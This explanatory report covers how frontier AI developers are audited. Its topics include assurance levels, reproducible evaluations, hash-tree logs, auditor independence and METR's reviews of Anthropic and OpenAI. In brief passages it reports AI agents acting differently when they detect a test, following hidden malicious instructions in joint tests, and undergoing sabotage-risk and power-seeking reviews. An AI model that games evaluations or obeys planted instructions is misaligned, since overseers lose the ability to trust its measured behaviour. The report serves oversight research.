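Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which state how much confidence an audit supports. Each successive level rules out more of what they call abstraction errors, in which an audit is right about the part it examined but wrong about the company as a whole. For example, a flagship chatbot may be safe while a version built for one customer is not, or the company may loosen a filter after the audit. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous together, and a company may defend its public website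 well but guard its model weights poorly.

| Level | Length and estimated cost | Main access | What the auditor takes on trust | What the audit can miss | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions, output scores, filters on or off, company statements, a few interviews | Most of what the company says | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems | Achievable now |
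| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; $1 million or more | Part of the model's internals, safety documents, incident records, samples of data, interviews across departments | That the samples are typical and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | Faults outside the samples; long-running concealment | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and training data, and the right to examine any system or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Sabotaged monitoring; collusion; tampered hardware | Possibly early 2027 |
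| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Hardware checks, tamper-evident logs, short-notice inspections, several independent teams | That well-studied cryptography is sound | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen | Possibly late 2027 |

The level describes the audit, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude at AAL-3 that its safeguards are terrible. Brundage and colleagues stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

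They propose AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI because it matches the best current practice and a small team can do it. It can reveal both dangerous abilities that ordinary tests bring out and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents. They concede that some professions would not call such limited work an audit, and its conclusions soon go out of date.

At AAL-2, auditors base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. This can expose carelessness and cherry-picked results, but not determined fraud. Brundage and colleagues propose AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, for example those that in the past year produced a system within three months of the state of the art. These companies will usually encounter new dangers first.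 Brundage and colleagues judge the goal useful and soon achievable, but they do not calculate how much risk each level would remove.

At AAL-3 and AAL-4, the company might be lying, so an auditor must know that nothing is missing. An employee can switch off a filter in a moment or carry weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Secret training runs are somewhat easier to detect because they use a lot of computing power, but detecting them requires very accurate records of how the chips were used. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and can account for 97% of their use. If the other 3,000 chips each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second for 90 days, they complete about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. That is close to the 10²⁵ at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

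The details that would reassure a sceptic are often the ones most worth stealing, and the hardware and cryptography that might protect them do not yet work at the necessary scale. The auditor would also need monitoring that detects changes immediately, because a finding can become false the day after the visit. Brundage and colleagues therefore describe AAL-3 as at least very difficult today and AAL-4 as infeasible. Their dates for reaching both levels assume large investments. They still think research on AAL-4 is worthwhile because rivals such as the United States and China might need that much certainty to rely on an agreement about AI.

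Real assessments may not fit one row of the table. METR's pilot at Anthropic had deeper access to the company's monitoring than AAL-1 requires, but one person did the work in three weeks and examined only some of the monitoring systems. The levels also do not come with error rates, and nobody will know how often "high assurance" conclusions are right until there are enough audits to compare with what happened later.

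### One claim at each level

Suppose a developer says, "Our safeguards block requests for help with weapons." An auditor can't test that claim until the parties agree on which weapons, models and users it covers, and what share of requests the safeguards must block. They might agree on the narrower claim that filters stop at least 99% of requests for help with biological weapons wherever people use the company's current models.

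At AAL-1, the auditor sends 1,000 private requests to the public version and none gets through. If the requests are a fair sample, the true failure rate is probably below 0.3%, by the same calculation as for the triage assistant's six patients over 80. The auditor also switches off the filters to see whether the model refuses by itself. The result supports the claim for one version and one way of reaching it. It does not cover determined attackers, who keep using whatever wording works rather than sending a fair sample of requests.

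At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests, reads the records of past failures and asks staff in several departments who can use the models without filters. That last question can matter more than the others. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026 its biological-weapons filters did not run on the platforms it uses to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms, and 133 million exchanges took place without the filters, though that number does not show that any were dangerous. Testers who queried only the public product during that period would have found the filters working. An AAL-2 auditor would have found the gap only by asking about the feedback platforms or including them in a sample.

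An AAL-3 audit would cover every route to the models by default, and automated monitoring would show the share of each platform's traffic that passed through the filters. A platform with no filtered traffic should stand out on the first day, provided the monitoring included it. At AAL-4, the auditor would also look for what the company had hidden, such as an unfiltered copy on unlisted chips. The auditor would need to reach this level to endorse the words "wherever people use the company's current models" to a reader who suspects the company of cheating.

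### Different reports for different readers

People who need the same evidence may need it for different purposes and have different rights to see it. An assessor can number the findings and prepare every version of the report from that list, so that readers with access to two versions can match the findings. Suppose the auditor of the weapons filter sends 600 requests in widely spoken languages and 200 in a less common one. The filter misses 12 of the requests in widely spoken languages (2%) and 60 of those in the less common one (30%).

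| Reader | What the report includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Scope, assurance level, conclusions and unresolved recommendations | The language, the requests and the filter's settings |
| Company's board | Every finding, its cause, the manager responsible and the cost of repair | Test questions that the auditor plans to use again |
| Regulator | Findings matched to legal duties, with test records and a list of refused evidence | Secrets that have no bearing on those duties |

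The law may give the regulator less than this, as in Illinois, where state officials receive a redacted copy. The public may also get less. Charnock and colleagues describe arrangements that allow the assessor to announce only that a review took place, or that let the developer block the findings through an exit clause. They warn that a bare announcement can create a false sense of security if people assume the review found no problems.

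Redaction can mislead even when there is a good reason for it. The auditor should not tell the public which language defeats the filter, because that would help attackers. But if the summary gives only the overall block rate of 91% (728 of 800 requests), readers may assume that the filter works about equally well in every language. The auditor could instead write that the filter missed 30% of requests in one category, left unnamed for security reasons. Readers would then know how serious the weakness is, and attackers would gain much less.

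METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) shows how an outsider can check redactions. Anthropic let METR read its full report on whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. METR judged the five redacted passages by their scope, the reasons given, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether they affected any of its disagreements with Anthropic. It found that publishing them would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without much improving public understanding, though the company could have released part of one passage. METR also distinguished between the February and March drafts it had seen, publishing a review of each and an appendix on the differences (METR, 2026).

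METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* drew on non-public information, but METR still criticised Anthropic in public, writing that the section did not adequately support its conclusion.

Information left out of a report is harder to judge than a redaction, because readers can't see where it is missing. Anthropic privately answered more than two dozen of METR's questions about the sabotage report. Its answers about a scan of the model's training tasks for incentives to seek power led METR to downgrade an issue from significant to minor. METR also learned that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, which Anthropic then checked by hand. METR marked where private information had changed its view, but it did not review whether Anthropic should have included each item in the report. Readers can therefore see that METR became less worried, but they have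 only part of the evidence for deciding whether to agree.

In other fields, if a company refuses to show auditors evidence without a good reason, they may draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that the evidence would have counted against the company. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to do the same, with arbitration for disputes. The rule would discourage developers from using secrecy to hide faults, while still letting a developer with a real trade secret explain why it needs protection.

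## Repeating a test and showing that its record is unaltered

Adverse inferences apply when a developer withholds evidence. If the developer hands over a test result, readers still need to know whether repeating the test would give the same result and whether anyone has altered the record.

### Repeating, rerunning and replicating

Suppose a laboratory sends a chatbot 300 requests for dangerous information and the chatbot answers 24 of them, a failure rate of 8%. There are three ways to check that figure:

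- *Repeating.* The same laboratory runs its own test again and changes nothing. This shows how much the figure moves by chance.
- *Rerunning.* Another laboratory uses the first one's prompts, code and settings. The result may turn out to depend on something peculiar to the first laboratory, such as an account on which the developer had switched off a filter.
- *Replicating.* Another laboratory writes its own prompts, scores the answers in its own way, and sees whether it reaches the same conclusion.

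Researchers have no universally accepted definition of "reproducibility", as Falade notes in *Cyber Security Requirements for Platforms Enhancing AI Reproducibility* (2023). Under one definition, it means that an outsider reruns the test with the original data and method, while "replicability" means applying the same analysis to new data, a check that falls between rerunning and replicating. An assessor who calls a result "reproducible" should therefore state who repeated what.

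*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on a joint exercise in which government institutes had two AI agents attempt 79 hacking tasks ten times each. One agent succeeded on some attempts and failed on others in 45 of the tasks, and the other did so in 39. If the institutes had run each task only once, about half the results would have depended partly on chance.

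Repeats and reruns do not expose a flaw in the test itself. One of those hacking tasks told the agents to read a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file was actually named "encrypt.py". This mistake directly caused four of the ten attempts at that task to fail, and anyone who reran the task with the same materials would have repeated the mistake. A laboratory that wrote its own tasks would avoid it, but when such a replication disagrees with the original, the cause is hard to find because the two laboratories did so many things differently, so it is usually sensible to rerun the original test first.

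### What to record

In its July 2026 guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the institutes' international network (NAAIMES) asks outside evaluators to keep full logs of the model's inputs and outputs, along with the settings needed to interpret them. The table combines this advice with other items a second laboratory would need.

| Item | What to write down | What can go wrong without it |
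|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact version, provider and date; which safeguards were on | The second laboratory tests a different model under the same name |
| Prompts | Full text, including hidden instructions, templates and translations | A small change in wording turns a refusal into an answer |
| Settings | Randomness, reasoning effort, length limits, attempts per prompt | One laboratory gives the model more chances to succeed |
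| Scoring code | Code version, any model used as a judge, its instructions, the rule for combining scores | The same answers get different scores |
| Software environment | Versions of libraries, files, tools and internet access | A missing file looks like a lack of ability |
| Random seeds | The starting numbers for every random choice a program makes | Nobody can recover which prompts the program drew |
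| Human judgements | Instructions to reviewers, each person's original label, disagreements | A later reader sees a consensus that never existed |

The rule for combining scores can affect a reported result more than the model's behaviour does. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt. Two laboratories could correctly report very different scores for it. One that reports the average success rate will publish about 30%, while one that gives the agent ten attempts and counts the task as solved if any of them works will expect 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%.

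Evaluators also need to record what they tried and dropped. They often adjust prompts and settings to get the best performance from a model, and NAAIMES recommends doing so on different questions from those used for the final score. It calls using the same questions for both one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this work. If a laboratory tried 40 prompts on the final questions and published the score from the best one, a rerun with that prompt could reproduce the score exactly, and readers would need the record of the other 39 to see that the score was inflated.

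Evaluators need not publish everything they record. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's institute wants evaluators to share enough information for others to understand, trust and responsibly use the results. But the Canadian institute would withhold material such as data on chemical weapons or details of successful jailbreaks, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the UK's AISI. A second laboratory could still rerun the test if it received the withheld material in confidence.

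In January 2026, the US standards institute NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for making evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible were "only beginning to emerge".

### Why a hosted model can give different answers

Many evaluators access a provider-run model over the internet. Even if they record every item in the table, they may get different answers to the same prompt.

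The most familiar reason a repeated test gives different answers is that the provider's software deliberately picks each token at random, weighted by the model's probabilities. A higher setting of a parameter called temperature makes it pick less likely tokens more often. At temperature zero it should always pick the most likely token, so the answers should be identical. NAAIMES warns that they can still vary, for example because of how providers group requests into batches.

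Batching can change a model's answer because computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change a sum. In the arithmetic most computers use, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A provider processes many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can affect the order in which its chips add numbers. This usually makes no visible difference, but if two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny change can alter which one scores higher. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so an answer that began "I can't" in one run may begin "I can" in another and continue from there.

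Providers also run the same model differently. They may store its weights less precisely to save memory, limit how much text it can process at once, or introduce a bug in the software around it. NAAIMES notes that a model can therefore have materially different capabilities at different providers. A developer may also update the model without changing the name customers see.

A random seed fixes only the random draws, so differences in rounding or the provider's configuration can still change the output. If the weights are public, a laboratory can prevent unannounced updates by keeping its own copy, but it can also set up that copy badly. The network advises comparing early results with published scores and investigating any large gap. A hosted model may not produce identical text when a test is repeated, so laboratories have to compare failure rates and allow for chance.

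### When two laboratories get different failure rates

Suppose a second laboratory tests the chatbot from the earlier example. It draws its own 300 prompts at random from the same large collection and finds 36 failures, or 12%, against the first laboratory's 24, or 8%. It is tempting to conclude that one laboratory did something wrong or that the model got worse. The gap is 4 percentage points, and the standard error, which measures how much such a gap typically varies by chance, is:

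SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

SE = √[(0.08 × 0.92)/300 + (0.12 × 0.88)/300] ≈ 0.024, or 2.4 percentage points

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of prompts. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed gap:

0.04 ± 1.96 × 0.0244 ≈ −0.008 to 0.088

The interval runs from about −0.8 to 8.8 percentage points. It includes zero, so chance could explain the whole gap. But the laboratories have too few prompts to rule out a real difference of 8 points, so they have not shown that they agree.

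To plan a better test, they can calculate how many prompts would give them an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of d = 4 points. Each laboratory needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

n = 7.84 × 0.1792 / 0.0016 ≈ 880

The 1.96 comes from the 95% interval and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Because the gap is squared, detecting a gap half as large would take about four times as many prompts.

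These formulas assume that the laboratories drew their prompts separately. If both send the same 300 prompts, the results are linked, because a prompt that defeats the model in one laboratory will probably defeat it in the other. A paired comparison, which looks at each prompt in both laboratories, takes this into account. Suppose 22 prompts cause failures in both laboratories, 2 only in the first and 14 only in the second. The totals are still 24 and 36. Prompts with the same result in both laboratories contribute nothing to the gap, so its standard error depends mainly on the b = 14 and c = 2 that differ:

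SE = √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n = √[16 − 144/300] / 300 ≈ 0.013

The interval is now about 1.4 to 6.6 points and excludes zero. If conditions in the two laboratories were the same, each of those 16 prompts would be equally likely to fail in either, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 2 would happen about 0.4% of the time. The same totals looked like chance when the prompts were separate, but they are now good evidence of a real difference, perhaps in a setting or a model version. The calculation cannot identify the cause, so someone has to read the 16 pairs of answers and compare the two records.

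Running the same 300 prompts ten times and counting 3,000 results does not make up for a shortage of prompts. The extra runs measure the model's randomness but add no new kinds of request. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend statistical models that treat variation between questions separately. They tried this approach on results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. NIST, which published the work, says the approach measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques in many cases.

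### Joint tests by government institutes

The ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science have worked through many of these difficulties together. The network, which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until late 2025, has published three joint exercises. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, a pilot, in November 2024. The second, in 2025, was on safety across languages. The third was on AI agents, and its results came out in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Adan and colleagues, writing in November 2026, found no later published exercise.

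The language exercise used prompts about privacy, copyright, violent and non-violent crime, and jailbreaks (Vij, Chua and colleagues, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2026). The agent exercise had two parts. In one, testers checked whether agents with simulated tools, such as email and payments, would commit fraud or leak private information. In the other, agents tried to solve hacking puzzles.

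| | Languages | Agents: fraud and leaks | Agents: hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Two, unnamed | Two openly released, unnamed |
| Size | About 700 prompts in the full set | 156 tasks per language | 119 tasks |
| Languages | Ten | Nine | Not compared |
| Main runs by | Singapore | Singapore | United Kingdom, EU AI Office, Australia |
| Runs behind the main results | One per language | One per language | Ten attempts per task |
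| Scoring | People and one AI judge | People and two AI judges | Whether the agent solved the puzzle |

Many of the disagreements were about scoring. In the language exercise, human reviewers judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The AI judge disagreed with the reviewers on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. Most often, these disagreements arose because the judge accepted answers that opened with a warning but then gave harmful information. For the agents, one AI judge disagreed with people on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23–41%. A laboratory that relied on an AI judge could therefore report a different failure rate from one that used people, even if both scored the same answers.

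Reviewers in the language exercise also sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. Because of differences in local law, a refusal that looked responsible to one institute could look unnecessary to another. The Canadian institute, which reviewed the Cantonese answers, pointed out that a prompt meant to test respect for copyright was about T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016.

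The agents' results in Farsi show how a result could be repeatable and still mislead. When an ordinary task contained a hidden malicious instruction, both agents behaved more safely in Farsi than in English. The Canadian analysts did not think this reflected greater caution. In Farsi, the agents more often failed to operate their tools, and they seemed less able to follow the hidden instructions. The analysts expect models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves. If another laboratory reran the test and got the same numbers, it would confirm that the agents behaved more safely in Farsi, but not that they were more cautious.

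The effect of temperature varied between tests and models. South Korea's institute varied the temperature for one agent in the fraud and leak tests and found no significant change. In the hacking strand, one model did worse at temperatures above 0.85, while the other was much less sensitive. Seah and colleagues suggest this was because the second model's other settings already prevented it from choosing very unlikely tokens. Two laboratories could therefore both report a temperature of 1.0 and still run different tests if their other settings differed. Seah and colleagues' closing summary attributes the decline to the wrong model, and readers can find the error only by checking the detailed results.

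Faults in the testing environment may also have made the agents look less able than they were. A keyword search found signs of faults, such as missing files or broken connections, in 13% of one agent's failed hacking attempts and 40% of the other's, although those tasks could still be solved by other routes. Doubling the limit on how much text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, produced almost no additional successes. Running ten attempts instead of five did little to reduce the uncertainty.

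The exercises are better evidence of why results diverge than of how often independent laboratories agree. As Adan and colleagues point out, the lead institutes ran the models and built the analysis tools. Most of the others translated, labelled or analysed material within that framework. Some institutes did rerun tests; Japan and Australia, for example, ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests themselves in slightly different computing environments. A proper replication, though, would give several institutes the same question, such as whether a model is less safe in Farsi, and let each design its own test. After a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, the members planned to agree on further guidance, particularly on agents, according to AISI.

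### A tamper-evident log with four entries

Suppose the second laboratory's record contains four entries: the test plan, the model version and settings, the result of 36 failures in 300, and a reviewer's signature. The developer would prefer 24 failures. With a tamper-evident log, others can detect whether anyone has changed the figure.

Such logs rely on a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short string of fixed length. The same text always produces the same string, and changing a single character produces a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find two texts that produce the same string. A hash tree combines the entries' hashes in three steps:

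1. Hash each entry separately, giving h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄.
2. Join h₁ and h₂ and hash the result to get h₁₂. Do the same with h₃ and h₄ to get h₃₄.
3. Join h₁₂ and h₃₄ and hash the result. This last string is the *root*.

If someone changes 36 to 24 in entry three, h₃ changes, and so do h₃₄ and the root. The hashes h₁, h₂, h₄ and h₁₂ stay the same. Anyone who copied the original root can recalculate the root from the four entries and see that it doesn't match their copy.

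The tree also lets the laboratory prove that an entry is in the log without showing the other entries, which is useful when those contain trade secrets. Suppose a regulator holds the root and receives entry three. The laboratory needs to supply only two hashes, h₄ and h₁₂. The regulator hashes the entry to get h₃, combines it with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines that with h₁₂, and compares the result with the root. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log of about a million entries needs 20 hashes. But an outsider could guess a very short entry, such as "pass" or "fail", by hashing both words and comparing the results with the entry's hash, so the laboratory should add a long random number to each entry before hashing it.

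None of this helps if the developer keeps both the log and the only copy of the root, because the developer could then change entry three and calculate a new tree. The laboratory has to give the root to someone else, such as the regulator, soon after the test. Buscemi and colleagues acknowledge that the assurance from the Configurator's log depends on who holds the root and on accurate clocks. The tree doesn't prove when anyone made an entry, but a dated copy of the root held by an outsider proves that the entries existed by that date.

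A hash tree also cannot show that an entry was true when someone made it. If the laboratory miscounted, or an employee typed 24 instead of 36, the log would preserve the false figure. An auditor can check for such errors by recalculating the result from the model's original answers, if those are in the log too.

The log also cannot show that it includes every run. A developer could test a model 20 times on a computer outside the logging system, then rerun the version of the test that gave the best result and log only that run. The developer can make this harder by logging the plan and the start of every run before anyone knows the outcome, so that an abandoned run leaves an entry with no result. An auditor could also compare the number of logged requests with the provider's billing records. If the log contains 300 requests and the bill covers 6,000, the developer would need to explain the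 difference. A developer that tests its own model on its own chips may have no such bill. The auditor would then have to run the test themselves or examine records of how the chips were used.

### When a result expires

A test result can become outdated even if its record is unaltered. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding about a frontier developer may become misleading within days or weeks as the model, the software around it and its users' behaviour change. By contrast, a certificate under the EU AI Act can last four or five years if nobody substantially modifies the system.

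Under their rule, a finding lapses when one of its validity conditions no longer holds, so someone has to notice the change. They suggest periodic in-depth assessments of things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, with reviews after major events and automatic monitoring of whatever changes fast. For the hospital's triage assistant, the arrangement might look like this:

| Validity condition | How someone would notice a change | What happens next |
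|---|---|---|
| The hospital uses version 3.1 | The provider must announce every update | The hospital keeps the old version until the auditor has rerun the tests |
| No serious harm suggests a new fault | Staff report incidents | The auditor reviews the case and may suspend the finding |
| Patients resemble those in the test | Software compares their ages and symptoms each month | The auditor tests the groups that have grown |
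| Nurses can overrule the assistant | The auditor interviews staff once a year | The hospital changes staffing or stops using the assistant |

Reviewing every small change by hand would be expensive, and a provider might put off useful repairs to avoid the review. Automatic reruns of the stored tests can screen out harmless updates, so the auditor only has to examine those that alter the results or add new functions. However, the provider will gradually learn what the stored tests contain, so the auditor also needs some new cases each time.

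Monitoring has to distinguish a real decline from chance. Suppose the assistant normally assigns a high enough urgency in 95% of urgent cases. Each day, the hospital runs it on 200 past urgent cases drawn at random from a large archive, and on average it makes 10 errors. If the hospital investigated whenever it saw more than 10 errors, chance alone would trigger an investigation several times a week. If it investigated only at 20 or more, chance would cause about one false alarm a year. If the true rate fell to 90%, the assistant would average 20 errors a day and set off the alarm on slightly more than half of all days, so the hospital would probably notice within a few days.

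The archive will not contain new diseases or new ways of writing notes, so the hospital also has to check a sample of the assistant's suggestions for current patients. Models may behave differently when they detect a test, as NAAIMES warned in 2026. In the English part of the fraud and leak tests, reviewers noted at least seven cases in which an agent seemed to detect that it was in a simulation. Real use is harder to score, because doctors may take days to establish how urgent a case was, and a nurse who follows a bad suggestion may leave no sign that it was wrong.

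Someone also needs the authority to act on an alarm at any hour. If the hospital must wait for the provider to agree that the finding has expired, patients could spend days relying on a result that everyone involved has reason to doubt.

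## Independence of auditors and the results of audits so far

A tamper-evident log can show whether anyone changed a result, but not whether the auditor picked easy tests or softened the conclusion to keep a client. The risk that an auditor will do this depends largely on how much the audited company can reward or punish it for its findings.

### Five parts of independence

An auditor can be free of the company in one respect and dependent on it in another, so it helps to ask about five things separately:

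- *Money.* Who pays, whether the fee depends on the result, and whether the auditor hopes to sell the company other services.
- *Choice of auditor.* Who picks the auditor and who can replace it.
- *Scope.* Who decides which systems, dates and questions the audit covers.
- *Publication.* Who can delete, delay or reword the findings.
- *Staff.* Whether the auditor's people used to work for the company, hope to work there, or have friends there.

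Friendship with company staff is the hardest of these to regulate. In September 2026, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies. Krywko asked two specialists about the idea in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who reports having audited about 30 AI companies, said that auditors who get a desk and join the staff for drinks "really become part of the company". Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But Chiodo also said that auditors need access to people more than to documents, which is hard to get from a distance. Replacing the evaluators every few months would limit the friendships but would require training new ones each time.

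### Whether paying clients get lenient auditors

The case against letting companies hire their own auditors is that a company prefers a favourable report and can switch auditors if it doesn't get one, so strict auditors risk losing clients. Lenient auditors can then come to dominate the market even if every auditor is honest. Suppose strict and lenient auditors each start with half the clients and never change their standards, and every year a fifth of the strict auditors' clients switch to lenient ones. After five years, the strict auditors have 0.5 × 0.8⁵, or about 16%, of the market.

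Credit ratings provide some evidence for this. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

Defenders of the arrangement reply that clients pay for an auditor's signature only while readers trust it, so one careless report could cost the auditor more than any single client brings in. Injured people may also sue, as the women with PIP breast implants did. Both restraints depend on someone discovering the error, and both are weaker when the client needs the report only to satisfy a law. Investors may put more trust in a company with a strict auditor, but a factory that needs a signature to stay open will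 look for the cheapest one the regulator accepts.

### The experiment in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested these arguments on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit. Each factory they studied hired a private auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution, and reported to the factory and the state regulator.

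The system's rules already included many of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years. An audit firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its certificate for inaccurate reports. But auditors and factories told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, roughly $200. That was less than the cost of taking the readings, which suggests some auditors never took them.

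The researchers worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. 3ie, an organisation that helped fund the study, puts the number at 233. There were four changes:

1. Each factory had to use an auditor whom the experiment had assigned to it at random.
2. The auditor received a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
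3. An independent technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat some of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that the chance of a repeat check was 20%.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how accurate the repeat checks showed them to be.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false figures were just below it. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to do this, a fall of 23 percentage points. The factories then polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), and the dirtiest ones made the largest cuts. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the improvement came from the incentives rather than from choosing better auditors.

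The researchers introduced all four changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed, although they have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself. The fall in pollution also depended on a regulator that already reserved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit. More truthful reports would probably have achieved much less if nobody had acted on them. According to 3ie, the regulator began changing its rules in response to the findings.

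The conflict of interest is much the same in AI, since companies choose their own auditors under the Illinois law and under the New York and EU laws discussed below. Repeat checks are useful only where a second assessor can measure the same thing. Rerunning 300 hostile prompts on a stored version of a chatbot is, if anything, easier than repeating a pollution reading, because emissions change from week to week. It is much harder to repeat a judgement that a company has a good safety culture.

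An auditor with few clients is also less likely to face a repeat check. If each report has a 20% chance of being checked, an auditor who falsifies three reports has about a 49% chance of having at least one of them checked (1 − 0.8³). An auditor who writes one report a year for a single frontier developer would be checked about once in five years. Random assignment also requires a pool of competent auditors with no ties to the company. The Gujarat system therefore suits hiring tools better than frontier models, where an overseer would do better to recheck part of every audit.

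### METR's investigation at OpenAI

METR's work at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face, is an unusually well-documented case of outsiders examining a frontier developer. It was an investigation rather than an audit in the strict sense, because the parties agreed on questions to answer, not requirements to judge OpenAI against.

No regulator ordered the investigation. METR had publicly called for independent researchers to examine serious incidents (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). METR reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, according to its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee under contract to METR carried out the investigation. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises between 29 July and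 16 August, and METR published the report on 26 August.

The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. For the first two of their three visits, OpenAI gave them records of about 285 agent runs. After the investigators noted in a draft that these records were incomplete, OpenAI increased the total to about 1,300.

The agreement limited the investigation to seven questions. Six were close to ones that METR had already proposed in public, and OpenAI added one on whether the nature of the benchmark had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The scope did not include the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach or the quality of the company's own investigation and repairs. A customer deciding whether to trust OpenAI's systems would probably have wanted those answers most. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* accurately describes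 METR's work as a third-party assessment of the models' behaviour, which is much narrower than an assessment of OpenAI.

METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave it free credits for roughly $400,000 worth of AI analysis. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) objects that OpenAI supplied the credits for an inquiry into its own agents, and that the model used for the analysis came from the same family as one that took part in the incident. METR noticed no case in which the analysis model lied but could not rule it out.

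METR couldn't spend the credits on salaries, so it had less reason to please OpenAI than if it had been paid a fee. But it needed the credits, because three people could not have read so much material in six days on their own. OpenAI also controlled how fast METR could use them. It raised the limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute over the three visits, but a less cooperative company could have kept the original limit until METR's time ran out.

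OpenAI could redact non-public information, so METR stated on the first page that the company had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report noted otherwise. OpenAI also allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. METR made corrections in response to the company's comments and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone.

In a footnote, METR says that its work relies on good relationships with companies, and that it did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. It admits that these concerns affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but stands by its substantive conclusions. Refusing fees does not remove this dependence, because an unpaid evaluator still needs the company's permission for the next evaluation.

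METR thinks the investigation sets an excellent precedent. A commenter on the LessWrong forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* criticised OpenAI for imposing extremely restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the US, and suggested making investigations compulsory after severe incidents. METR's investigation was clearly better than no outside investigation. But OpenAI had a say in whether it happened, which questions it covered and what the report left out, and an airline can't decide any of those things after a crash.

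### Compulsory audits and their scope

Two compulsory audit schemes have run long enough to produce results. New York City's law on hiring tools took effect in July 2023, and large online platforms published their first audits under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) at the end of 2024. Both schemes have disappointed researchers. Some of the problems come from the audits' scope or criteria, so a more independent auditor would not have solved them.

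In New York, the main problem of scope is that employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants. Consumer Reports, one of the organisations behind the study, narrows the count in *New Research* to the 267 employers with open jobs in the city. These employers had 14 reports and 12 notices, so the share with an audit report was still about 5%.

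The other 95% were not necessarily breaking the law, because a tool is covered only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit. *Null Compliance* takes its title from the resulting uncertainty, since an outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, considers itself exempt or is breaking the law.

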